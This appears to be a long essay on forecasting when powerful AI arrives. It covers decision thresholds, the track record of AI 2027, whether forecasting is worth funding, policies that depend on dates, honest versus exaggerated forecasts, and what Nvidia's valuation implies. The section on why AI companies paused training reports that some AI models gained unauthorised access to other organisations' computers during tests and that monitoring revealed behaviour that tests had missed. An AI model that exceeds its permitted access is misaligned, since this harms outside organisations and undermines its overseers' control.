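One reply to titotal is that people who ignore forecasts still rely on one. A student who finishes her degree as planned, or a council that leaves its budget alone, is assuming that AI won't change much before the plan produces its benefits. The other part of the reply is that AI policy may have no plan that works well whenever powerful AI arrives. An adviser who expects it in three years might ally with the current administration, while one who expects it in thirty might spend a decade building expertise. Someone who tried to do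 half of each could end up with little influence in either case.

This shows that everyone needs some probability, but not that they should take it from a flawed model. Suppose a council starts with a 20% chance of early arrival and then reads a model that gives 60%. It thinks the model has a 25% chance of being sound and is otherwise no evidence. Its new probability should be 30% (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%). If the council would prepare at any probability above 10%, it should prepare with or without the model. The model changes the decision only if that threshold is between 20% and 30%. A council that trusted the model completely would prepare at any threshold up to 60%, and might pay for a scheme it would have rejected had it allowed for the model's flaws.

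The forecasters' model may have been the least bad one available, as they argued when they challenged critics to do better, but that isn't enough to make it worth following. Dev's warnings in the retraining example were better than chance, yet the councils that followed them did worse than they would have by ignoring him.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes titotal's challenge but finds that it sometimes demands too close a fit with past data. This objection seems fair for people who have to decide by a deadline, because they only need a model whose likely errors are too small to change their decision. By this standard, the model behind *AI 2027* could support precautions that take little money or effort and would be worthwhile on several of the six curves, but not a step that takes a lot of either, is hard to undo, and makes sense only if AI arrives in 2027.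 The reply to titotal counts reduced savings and delayed children as reasonable hedges, but people can't always reverse them.

### Whether forecasting earns its money

Critics also object that forecasting has achieved little. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 post by a forecaster called Marcus, estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on it. Marcus was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction site, for about a year, and says he would gain status if people thought forecasting useful. He compares it to blockchain, a tool whose enthusiasts went looking for problems to solve. Work on other causes has saved about 200,000 lives from malaria and got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, but Marcus knows of no decision that forecasting improved to comparable effect. He suspects that donors keep paying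 for it because it is fun and has become part of their culture.

Several people who work in forecasting answered him. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute said its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and it had advised senior American security officials, but most details were confidential. In one public example, forecasters in a tournament predicted that AI would soon master most existing tests, which partly inspired Coefficient Giving, the funder where Levin works, to offer money for better ones. A member of the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for organisations, agreed that too much money had gone to platforms and research. He said the centre earns most of its income from clients who want help with decisions, and was advising a British minister's team.

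A grant-maker at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 65% than to one of 63%. Most of the people he had interviewed about a recent grant valued the work that goes into a forecast more than the number. That work requires an organisation to ask a precise question, bring disagreements into the open and write down its reasons.

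All three have a professional interest in forecasting, and outsiders can't check confidential successes. Paying clients are better evidence, although organisations also pay for a lot of bad advice. Before this debate, Coefficient Giving had closed its Forecasting Fund, which granted $15.9 million in 2025. It may still support forecasting from other budgets.

Even if Marcus is right, people shouldn't necessarily ignore existing forecasts. A donor has to ask whether another million dollars would do more good in forecasting than in malaria prevention, but the council can read a published forecast for free, so the forecast only has to be worth the time it takes to read.

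### Which policies need a date

In a report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AI arrives. Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the report, and human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The classification rests on argument rather than measurement, so readers can judge it by its reasoning.

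| Kind of policy | When to act | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Now, whatever the forecast | Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, monitoring of trends, forums for international coordination |
| Needs an early date | Only if early arrival is likely enough | Aggressive safety requirements in the near term |
| Needs a late date | Only if late arrival is likely enough | A wait-and-see approach to workforce adjustment |
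| Security and safety | When AI demonstrates a dangerous capability | Stricter protection for a model that could help someone to make a biological weapon |
| Economic adjustment | When effects on jobs, wages or productivity appear | Retraining, higher unemployment insurance |
| Innovation | Continuously | Research, training of specialists, computing infrastructure |

Telling officials what to watch is more useful than telling them to ignore dates. Some observations should also change which forecasts they believe. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI had substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away. They also regard growth in computing power and investment as fairly robust signals of where AI is heading, and predictions of a particular year as weak ones.

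Waiting for evidence works only if there is enough time to respond once it appears. A government can't detect a dangerous capability in a model unless it already has trained evaluators and access to the model. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines for security. In early 2026, their RAND report described AI models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in fields such as cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that by August OpenAI was applying its strictest controls to models called Astra because they might reach a critical level of cyber capability. A government that began recruiting evaluators when it read the RAND report would have had about six months to prepare.

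The robust policies also take time to mature, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many would not be ready in time if the earliest forecasts are right. The policies are robust in that nobody is likely to regret starting them, but how much to spend on them, and how fast, still depends on the date.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make similar recommendations in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adapt to new technology. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it, for example by improving ordinary defences against cyberattacks. They oppose drastic measures, such as letting only a few organisations develop powerful AI, because these would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

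Elmore says a pause makes sense whatever date is forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say much the same of resilience, but they oppose drastic measures such as a pause. The two sides disagree about how dangerous AI is and how well ordinary defences would cope, and a more accurate date would not settle either question. However, the case for relying on resilience depends on AI spreading slowly. If AI took over its own research next year and improved rapidly, those defences would have far less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

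### What made AI companies stop

In practice, AI companies paused training in 2026 after something went wrong. OpenAI suspended internal use of a model built to work for long periods because monitoring had revealed behaviour that its tests had missed (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*). It restored limited access in July. The same month, OpenAI found that its systems had gained unauthorised access to another company's computers during a test. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored this work case by case.

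In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the largest planned run remained on hold after the two weeks, while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI started the largest run on 28 August. It said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It expected the standards to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

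In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a configuration error gave another research model limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

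Anthropic also acted after incidents in which its models reached real organisations' systems during faulty tests. In August it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

Forecasts still had some influence on these decisions. OpenAI kept its strictest controls for the Astra models because of what they might soon be able to do, which is a very short-range forecast. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was revising its main safety document because its models were approaching the critical thresholds described there. Although the incidents seem to have determined when OpenAI stopped, the capabilities it expected helped determine how strict its restrictions were.

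Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied more on expected progress when he called for a slowdown on 12 September. In June he had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he said that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Within days, Anthropic had committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company would do the same. But OpenAI's next pause came after another incident.

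This is only weak evidence that incidents influence companies more than forecasts do. Amodei wrote after a summer of incidents, which may have made his forecast more persuasive. Companies also choose which reasons to give in public. And Amodei asked for more, since a company can pause its own training for two weeks much more easily than an industry can agree to slow down.

An AI company can more safely wait for an incident before acting than a government can, because it can switch off its own computers the same day, while a law may take years. Waiting also works only if someone notices the incident and the damage is small enough to repair. Even OpenAI's response relied partly on earlier forecasting, because most of the safety document it was revising dated from 2023, before anyone had built a model that came near the document's critical thresholds.

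## Which way forecasts have erred, and what each error costs

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but forecasters have also predicted test scores, company revenues and other things for dates that have now passed, and those predictions give some idea of which way forecasters err. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of the things its authors could measure. Yet a large group of forecasters who mostly expected powerful AI early predicted far too little revenue for AI companies, and far too late a date for when AI might help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons.

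### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most early forecasts because it contains many dated figures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the same team, compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. It gives each figure a pace, where 100% means reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means it moved half as fast. It puts the overall pace at about 65%, so a change that the scenario expected to take a year would take about eighteen months.

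In the scenario, AI takes over programming around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication, and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of that year, about 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the first step would take 32 months and the second 49, which moves the dates to December 2027 and May 2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and after allowing for that they arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

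The 65% is an average of very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than the scenario's leading company did, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario also put one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the authors judged that the real lead among American companies was at most two months.

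The average also depends on the method. Grouping the predictions by subject before averaging them, as the forecasters did, gives 58–66%. Averaging the fifteen predictions one by one gives 75%, or 84% for the median prediction, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power. For METR's time horizon, the pace was 104% of that in a typical run of the forecasters' model and 66% of that in the curve they originally showed, which contained an error. The forecasters were grading themselves, so they had an interest in the choice of method, but they chose the less flattering average. All of these averages are below 100%.

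In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. The group had meanwhile dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores on which the scenario had done badly, so the increase doesn't show that AI had sped up. The group also reported new misses. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group hadn't heard of this happening and thought it would have. The group's largest error was about public concern, which had not grown in the survey it used.

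One of the measures that lagged behind the scenario may since have caught up. The scenario predicted that AI would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and in February its authors judged this to be behind schedule. In November they took METR's report on Anthropic to imply a factor of 1.7. If the two figures measure the same thing, the scenario was nearly on time for the quantity that matters most to its story, though outsiders can't see all the evidence. The same forecasters had been too early and moved their dates later during 2025. METR's report then surprised them, and on their own reading their forecasts the next year were too late.

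### Early forecasts that are not yet due

The early forecast by the most famous author, Amodei, has not been scored. In January 2025, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". *Broad Timelines* records that a month later he said it would come "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. A year after the first statement, Fortune (2026) reported that he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, which would be by about January 2028, only slightly later than the end of his first window.

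Amodei's window is still open, and it will be hard to judge his forecast when it closes. "Most likely" could mean a 90% chance or only that no other pair of years was likelier, and "possibly" rules out nothing. Only the 2030 limit commits him to much. The target is vague too. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is a higher standard than being smarter than almost all humans. A critic and a supporter could look at the same system in December 2027 and disagree about whether he had been right.

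*Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is in a similar position. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2026 forum post, says he was wrong to predict that secret methods would give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. It leaves his main claim, AGI by 2027, open, with eighteen months left. So the boldest early forecasts can't be checked until about the same time, and until then the record consists mostly of secondary predictions.

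### Where forecasters were too late

The best evidence on the other kind of error comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast, around the start of 2025, AI progress by the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

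| Question | At about the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
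| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on mathematics and research problems, too high on SWE-bench, and too low on cybersecurity and computer use. Revenue was almost twice what they forecast, only partly because the starting figure they saw was several months old. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

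Forecasters also underestimated danger, at least as OpenAI measured it. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up, though those probabilities implied that only one or two would. If the three events were independent, the chance of all three was about 12% (0.6 × 0.65 × 0.3), which is low but not low enough to show that the forecasts were bad. The weapons forecast is more worrying because the same mistake has occurred elsewhere. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biologists drastically underestimated how much AI would help people in this field.

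These forecasters expected faster progress than almost anyone else, so most other people would presumably have underestimated revenue by even more. But they expected the public to be about three times as worried as it was. A forecaster who is right about the technology may still be wrong about how quickly people will react to it, which matters to anyone who hopes public alarm will lead to new laws.

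### What a moving date reveals

Long-range forecasts can't yet be checked against outcomes, but we can see how forecasters have revised them, which has mostly been towards earlier dates. In a survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines better than humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. On Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI fell from about fifty years to about five within five years, as the forecast date moved from around 2070 to around 2030.

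Forecast dates have since moved slightly later. In July 2026 the Metaculus date was October 2032, about two years later than the 2030 date implied by the five-year wait forecast in 2025. Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, then moved it earlier again this year. Sarma and colleagues call such revisions healthy and note that they are small compared with the earlier shift.

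A small move to a later date may not reflect any new evidence. Suppose Ana had given a 10% chance that AI would be able to keep a small firm's books by the end of 2028, and that year ends without it happening. She removes that 10% and scales up the probabilities for later years in proportion, so that they total 100%. Her new median is 2036, when her old forecast reached 55%, halfway between 10% and 100%. Her old median was 2034, so her date has moved two years later although nothing has surprised her. Critics who complain that AGI is always a few years further off are sometimes describing this kind of change.

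A single surprise can justify a big revision, but forecasters who keep moving their dates earlier have probably been reacting too slowly. If Ana expects that next year she will raise her probability of AI by 2034, she already has a reason to raise it now. This pattern counts against the late forecasts of five years ago, but it doesn't prove that today's forecasts are too late. Forecasters who have learned that they reacted too slowly can overreact, and a forecast of 2070 could still turn out to be right.

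### From one year to ten

Older forecasts of AI have a worse record. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", so their expertise was probably not helping. Most of these predictions were informal, though, with vague targets, and nobody kept track of them. Today's forecasters state their probabilities and revise them in public, which makes their mistakes easier to find but not necessarily fewer.

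So far, scores on the one-year questions haven't shown whose ten-year forecasts to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

This could happen even if one group is badly wrong about the long run, because the two groups may agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. Erdil can expect the same benchmark scores as Lifland but think they are weaker evidence of whether AI can do a job.

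Suppose early forecasters give a 70% chance that a certain score will pass some mark next year, and late forecasters give 65%. If it passes, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should now favour the early group by 70 to 65, or give it a 52% chance of being right. Thirty such results, all independent, would raise that only to about 90%. If one group had said 50% and the other 10%, a single success would have raised the first group's chance to 83%. To learn who is right about the long run, people should look for questions on which the two sides disagree now. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about eight-hour software tasks is a good example, because superforecasters answered 2028 and the public 2037.

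Small errors also grow the further ahead one forecasts. A forecaster who expects revenue to multiply by 2.5 each year when it actually multiplies by 4.8 is off by a factor of about two after one year and, if both rates held, about seven after three. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody knows whose long-range forecasts to prefer, since AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but lack the researchers' technical knowledge.

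On this record, forecasters in both camps can predict scores on existing tests a year ahead reasonably well. They are worse at predicting money, danger and public opinion, and their errors there do not all run in the same direction. The record therefore doesn't justify adding ten years to a forecast of AGI or subtracting ten years from it.

### What each error costs

An error in a forecast date does harm only if someone would have acted differently without it. Whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 matters to a council whose retraining scheme takes two years to set up. If the council starts now, the scheme will be ready for an arrival in 2030 but useless for one in 2027. Sarma and colleagues say the choice between those dates makes little practical difference, which may be true for someone deciding whether AI deserves attention at all.

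People who want to plan for early dates often argue that being unprepared is much worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues describe both outcomes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, regulators may have to improvise, and a country may fall behind rivals with a better plan. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities, skilled staff and monitoring, all of which it can use in the meantime.

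That comparison weighs a disaster against the most useful kind of preparation, but other kinds do damage. Strict rules may cost a start-up more than it can afford and a large company very little. They may discourage people from sharing models openly, which would give a few companies more power. They may also prevent defenders from using AI against attackers. Badly drafted rules will stop some researchers from starting projects, and nobody can count the discoveries they would have made. Preparing for a distant danger also uses money that could be spent on a present one.

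Sarma and colleagues think people tend to underrate these losses because they are spread out and slow to appear, while a disaster is vivid and easy to blame on someone. This seems right for regulation, but the reverse may be true for spending. Any journalist can find an unused retraining scheme in the budget, while a worker who lost her job for lack of one may never know that one was possible. An official who wants to avoid blame may therefore regulate too quickly and spend too slowly.

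Their most important warning is that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any amount of precaution. Someone who imagines a large enough loss has reason to act on any probability of it, however small, so the forecast no longer matters.

The mistake is to assume that each precaution prevents the whole loss. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early and causes a loss of £100 million, which is £20 million on average, and that every £4 million spent on precautions halves whatever loss remains. The first £4 million saves £10 million on average and the next saves £5 million. A third would save only £2.5 million, so the government should stop at £8 million. If the loss were £1 billion, it should make five payments, or £20 million. If the loss were £1 trillion, ten thousand times the original figure, it should make fifteen payments, or £60 million, which is only seven and a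 half times the original spending.

The halving is an assumption, and reducing some dangers may take one very large effort that achieves nothing until it is complete. But anyone who argues for more precaution because the stakes are enormous should be able to say how much of the danger the next precaution would remove. They should also count any large losses it could cause. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe also risks causing one if it leaves a handful of companies in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

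Precautions that require little sacrifice raise few of these difficulties. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The companies acted because the possible harm was very large and the safeguards still let them release their products.

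### Whether forecasters should lean early

Even if being caught unprepared is usually the worse mistake, a forecaster doesn't need to announce a somewhat higher probability of early arrival than she believes. People who use the forecast already take the difference in harm into account when they decide how high the probability must be before they act. If the forecaster also raises the probability, as a doctor might exaggerate the risks of smoking, she counts that difference a second time.

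Suppose Ana correctly believes there is a 20% chance that the bookkeeping AI will arrive by the middle of 2030, and two organisations rely on her forecast. A staffing agency can spend £50,000 on plans that would save it £1 million if the AI arrived by then, so the spending is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%. A college can spend £5 million on replacing its bookkeeping courses, which would save it £10 million if the AI arrived by then, so its threshold is 50%.

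| | Staffing agency | College |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing | £50,000 | £5 million |
| Average loss if it doesn't prepare, at the true 20% | £200,000 | £2 million |
| Threshold | 5% | 50% |
| Decision if Ana reports 20% | Prepare | Don't prepare |
| Decision if Ana reports 60% | Prepare | Prepare |
| Average cost of her exaggeration | Nothing | £3 million |

Reporting 60% instead of 20% doesn't help the agency, which would have prepared anyway, and it leads the college to spend £5 million to avoid an average loss of £2 million. In general, the higher figure changes the decisions only of users who would prepare at 60% but not at 20%, and all of them were right not to prepare.

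Exaggeration can help if users have set their thresholds for acting too high. A minister who has never considered what an unprepared country would lose may think he needs a 50% chance before he acts, when 10% should be enough. Ana could get him to do the right thing by telling him 60%. She could also tell him what he stands to lose, which would correct his mistake without misleading the college.

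People who use forecasts might also discount them. If officials halve every alarming figure they hear, a forecaster who wants them to believe 20% has to say 40%. Once they suspect she is inflating her figures, they will discount them more, and she will have to exaggerate further. Someone who hears her for the first time and believes her will think the risk is much higher than she does.

A forecaster can still correct a model that she thinks is wrong. Lifland's model for *AI 2027* gave December 2028 as the date for a superhuman coder, but he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes and put his own median at 2030. In August he told readers of the AI Futures Project that 2030 now looked closer to the truth. He moved the date to make it more accurate, whereas a forecaster who shades her figures moves it because of what she wants people to do.

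A planner may still want one date to work towards, and that date can properly be earlier than the median. Suppose the council has to choose when its scheme will be ready. Each year that the scheme stands ready before the AI arrives costs £1 million, and each year that the AI is here without the scheme costs £4 million. Moving the date back by a year saves £1 million if the AI has not arrived by then and costs £4 million if it has. The two balance when the chance that it has arrived is one in five:

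chance of arrival by the planning date = 1/(1 + 4) = 20%.

For Ana's forecast, that is the middle of 2030, more than four years before her median of the end of 2034. Delaney's rule of planning for the date with a 30% chance fits the same formula, and is right for someone who loses about 2.3 times as much (0.7/0.3) from a year of being unprepared as from a year of being ready too soon. People with a different ratio would need a different percentage. They can all use the same honest forecast, as long as nobody mistakes the council's planning date for Ana's opinion about when the AI will come.

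### False alarms and credibility

Anyone who acts on small probabilities will usually prepare for something that doesn't happen. If the staffing agency prepared for every event with a 5% chance of happening, nineteen out of twenty of its preparations would be unnecessary, even though it was right to prepare each time. But after several unnecessary preparations, its managers might start ignoring forecasts.

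In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord warns that a year named in public may "come and go without incident", and that people will then dismiss both the forecasters and the wider community around them. He says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining. He thinks this will happen to some extent with 2027, because the 2027 scenario is so widely known and so many news outlets reported it as a definite prediction.

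When Ord wrote this, he could fairly say that the public had misread an illustrative scenario. But since November, the forecasters who wrote the scenario have given roughly even odds that AI will surpass top experts before 2028. If 2028 begins without such an AI, a 50% forecast will have been no more wrong than right, but newspapers may report it as a failure.

Forecasters who exaggerate a risk should lose much more trust when nothing happens than those who state it accurately. Suppose Ana gives an event a 20% chance, and an official thinks she is equally likely to be an honest forecaster, whose 20% means 20%, or an alarmist, whose events happen only 5% of the time. If the event doesn't happen, the official's confidence that she is honest should fall from 50% to about 46%, because that outcome had an 80% chance if she was honest and a 95% chance if she wasn't. If Ana had exaggerated and said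 60%, the official would compare a 40% chance with a 95% one, and his confidence should fall to about 30%. If the true chance is 20%, her forecast will look like a false alarm four times out of five.

The council can also reasonably count lost trust when deciding whether to act. It gained £2.8 million on average from Carla's advice. If a false alarm would make it ignore the next forecaster as good as Carla, it would lose that gain, so preparing now would cost £10 million, plus £2.8 million if the AI doesn't arrive early. The council should then prepare if the chance of early arrival is above about 12.5% (12.8/102.8), instead of 10%. The risk of a false alarm is therefore a reason to wait for slightly stronger evidence, but a weak one when the possible loss is large. Missing a real danger would damage trust too, which brings the threshold back down.

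Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has raised the worry that early warnings will desensitise policymakers. In his newsletter, *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) discussed what people should do if they expect powerful AI within a couple of years. One option he considered was to publicise or even demonstrate particular misuses of AI to get policymakers' attention. He wrote that if the misuses then failed to occur, the person who had warned of them could look like Chicken Little, and officials would take less notice of later risks. A demonstration might also give somebody the idea of misusing AI in that way.

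Clark was questioning whether his own recommendations went far enough, though the passage read alone could pass for advice to keep quiet. Until then he had recommended only measures that would be useful whenever AI came, such as independent testing of AI systems, better monitoring of the economy, and stronger security at AI companies. He had begun to fear that powerful systems would arrive at the end of 2026 or in 2027, in which case he thought these measures would almost certainly not be enough. He mentioned lost credibility as one of the drawbacks of going further, and left open whether it was worth accepting.

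Clark worked at OpenAI in 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to do harm. By the time he looked back on the decision five years later, anyone could train a model of that standard for about $20, as Simon Willison notes on his weblog. The warning looks like a false alarm for GPT-2, but OpenAI was roughly right about the kind of harm that later models would bring. Bengio and colleagues now report that people use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail.

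Warnings about AI may often fail in this way, because it is easier to see what a technology could do than when it will do it. Clark compared this to investors, who can be right about where a market is going and run out of money before it gets there. Someone who warns policymakers can reduce the risk by stating separately what AI will do and when, for example by saying that AI will make fraud cheaper and that there is a 20% chance it will do so on a large scale within two years. If that doesn't happen within two years, officials have reason to adjust the 20%, but little reason to stop worrying about fraud.

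## What Nvidia's share price and interest rates say about AI progress

Market prices are worth looking at because they combine the judgements of many investors, who lose money if they are wrong about AI, whereas a forecaster may lose only some credibility. People most often cite the share price of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and long-term interest rates, which follow from the prices of government bonds. Estimating a date for AGI from either one requires a model, so the estimate depends on that model as well as on the market price.

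### From a share price to sales

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. Investors value a dollar of profit less the longer they have to wait for it and the riskier it is, so they *discount* future profits at a yearly rate. At 9%, a payment of $109 next year is worth $100 today. Anyone who knows the total value of a company's shares can assume a discount rate and a profit margin, then calculate how much the company has to sell to justify that value.

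*Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, a set of slides from New York University's business school, calculates the sales Nvidia would need to justify a value of $5 trillion, which the company passed in late 2025. Suppose investors want 9% a year, and Nvidia's profits grow by 4% a year for ever, about as fast as the economy. Growth gives investors four of their nine percentage points, so Nvidia has to pay them the other five in cash, which comes to $250 billion next year. It also has to keep about 6% of its profit to finance its growth, so it needs a profit of about $267 billion. Nvidia was making 53 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, so it would need sales of about $503 billion next year or, at that growth rate, $483 billion this year.

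At the time, Nvidia's sales were running at about $228 billion a year. The longer investors wait, the more sales Nvidia needs to justify its share price. If it takes five years to reach a steady state and pays investors only 2% a year in the meantime, its value has to grow by 7% a year to give them the 9% return they require. That is a 40% increase over five years, so the annual sales it needs also rise by 40%, to $678 billion.

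Calculations like these show what has to happen but don't predict whether it will. In August 2023, Fortune's *Nvidia's A.I.-fueled profit beat has investors cheering* (2023) calculated that Nvidia would have to raise its profit to $104 billion a year by 2030. In the three months to 25 October 2026, its profit was $65.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At that rate it would make $261 billion in a year, two and a half times a 2030 target that had seemed demanding.

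### Todd's estimate and what Nvidia has sold

In May 2024, *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars* (Todd, 2024) extended the calculation from Nvidia to its customers. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared Nvidia's price with those of other companies and assumed it was about as risky as they were, so he mostly didn't need to choose a discount rate. On this reading, the price implied that the AI chip market would grow to more than $180 billion a year and then expand at an ordinary pace, reaching about $200 billion by 2027. The market would have to be bigger if Nvidia's margins or market share fell, and Todd assumed that neither would.

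Somebody also has to earn enough from AI to pay for the chips, and Todd estimated how much.

| What AI revenue has to cover | Todd's assumption | Total a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Read from Nvidia's price | $200 billion |
| Other hardware and electricity as well | Another 80% | $360 billion |
| AI software companies' staff as well | At least another 40% | About $500 billion |
| Normal profits as well | Ordinary profit margins | $800 billion |

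He assumed that AI companies would capture about a quarter of what their products were worth to customers, so customers would have to value those products at around $3 trillion a year. He also assumed that spending on chips would grow by 35% a year until 2027, matching Nvidia's average growth over the previous five years.

Nvidia has since sold more in six months than the $180 billion that Todd inferred from its share price as a yearly figure for the whole market. It reported data-centre sales of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, a rate of $430 billion a year. Those sales were 21% higher than in the quarter before, so the six-month total was about $196 billion.

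Investors in 2024 did not necessarily underestimate AI, because a share price reflects an average over everything that might happen. If they had given the market an even chance of reaching $360 billion a year and an even chance of collapsing to nothing, the average would also have been $180 billion, and sales of $430 billion would have been only moderately better than the good outcome they had in mind. Wayne Chang, commenting on Todd's post, pointed out that the same price could also mean $180 billion by 2027, 2030 or 2035. Another commenter, Grayden, said Todd could claim only that his scenario was consistent with the price. Todd largely accepted this and made the introduction more cautious, though he thought the broad conclusion would hold under reasonable changes to his assumptions.

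The later steps in his chain are still in doubt. By his ratios, chip sales of $430 billion a year would require about $1.1 trillion a year in AI revenue to cover costs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning a combined $30 billion or so a year. That comparison leaves out a lot, since companies such as Google also use AI to improve products that already make money. Still, one reply in the comments on Todd's full article says it wouldn't be surprising if revenue stayed too low and spending on chips crashed. Nvidia's sales show that its customers expect high demand for AI, but they don't yet show that this expectation is correct.

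### Why the price is not a forecast of capability

Even a correct forecast of AI's abilities would not be enough to predict Nvidia's share price, partly because margins can change while demand stays strong. Nvidia expects sales of about $130 billion next quarter, up 12%. But Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects to keep only 71–72% of those sales after production costs, compared with 74.8% last quarter. The amount left over would therefore rise by only about 7%.

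Nvidia's share price also depends on competition. *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong* (Ramaswamy, July 2026) noted that the shares had risen only 10% that year, although analysts expected revenue to rise 83%. Shares in AMD, a much smaller rival, had risen 142%. *NVIDIA since 2012* (DeLong, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report from the same month that Nvidia had lost $1 trillion in value as investors moved their money to other chip makers, especially memory makers. Nvidia's shares were trading at 18 times the profit expected over the next year.

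With the 9% discount rate from the slides, that multiple implies that Nvidia's profits will grow by only about 3.8% a year after the coming year, roughly as fast as the economy. Investors could have expected AI progress to stall, but they could equally have expected rapid progress on other companies' chips, or a fall in Nvidia's margins. Different assumptions can also produce a very different value from the same public information. The Information reports that UBS HOLT, a well-known model for valuing shares, gave Nvidia a value of $22 trillion when its market value was $4.46 trillion.

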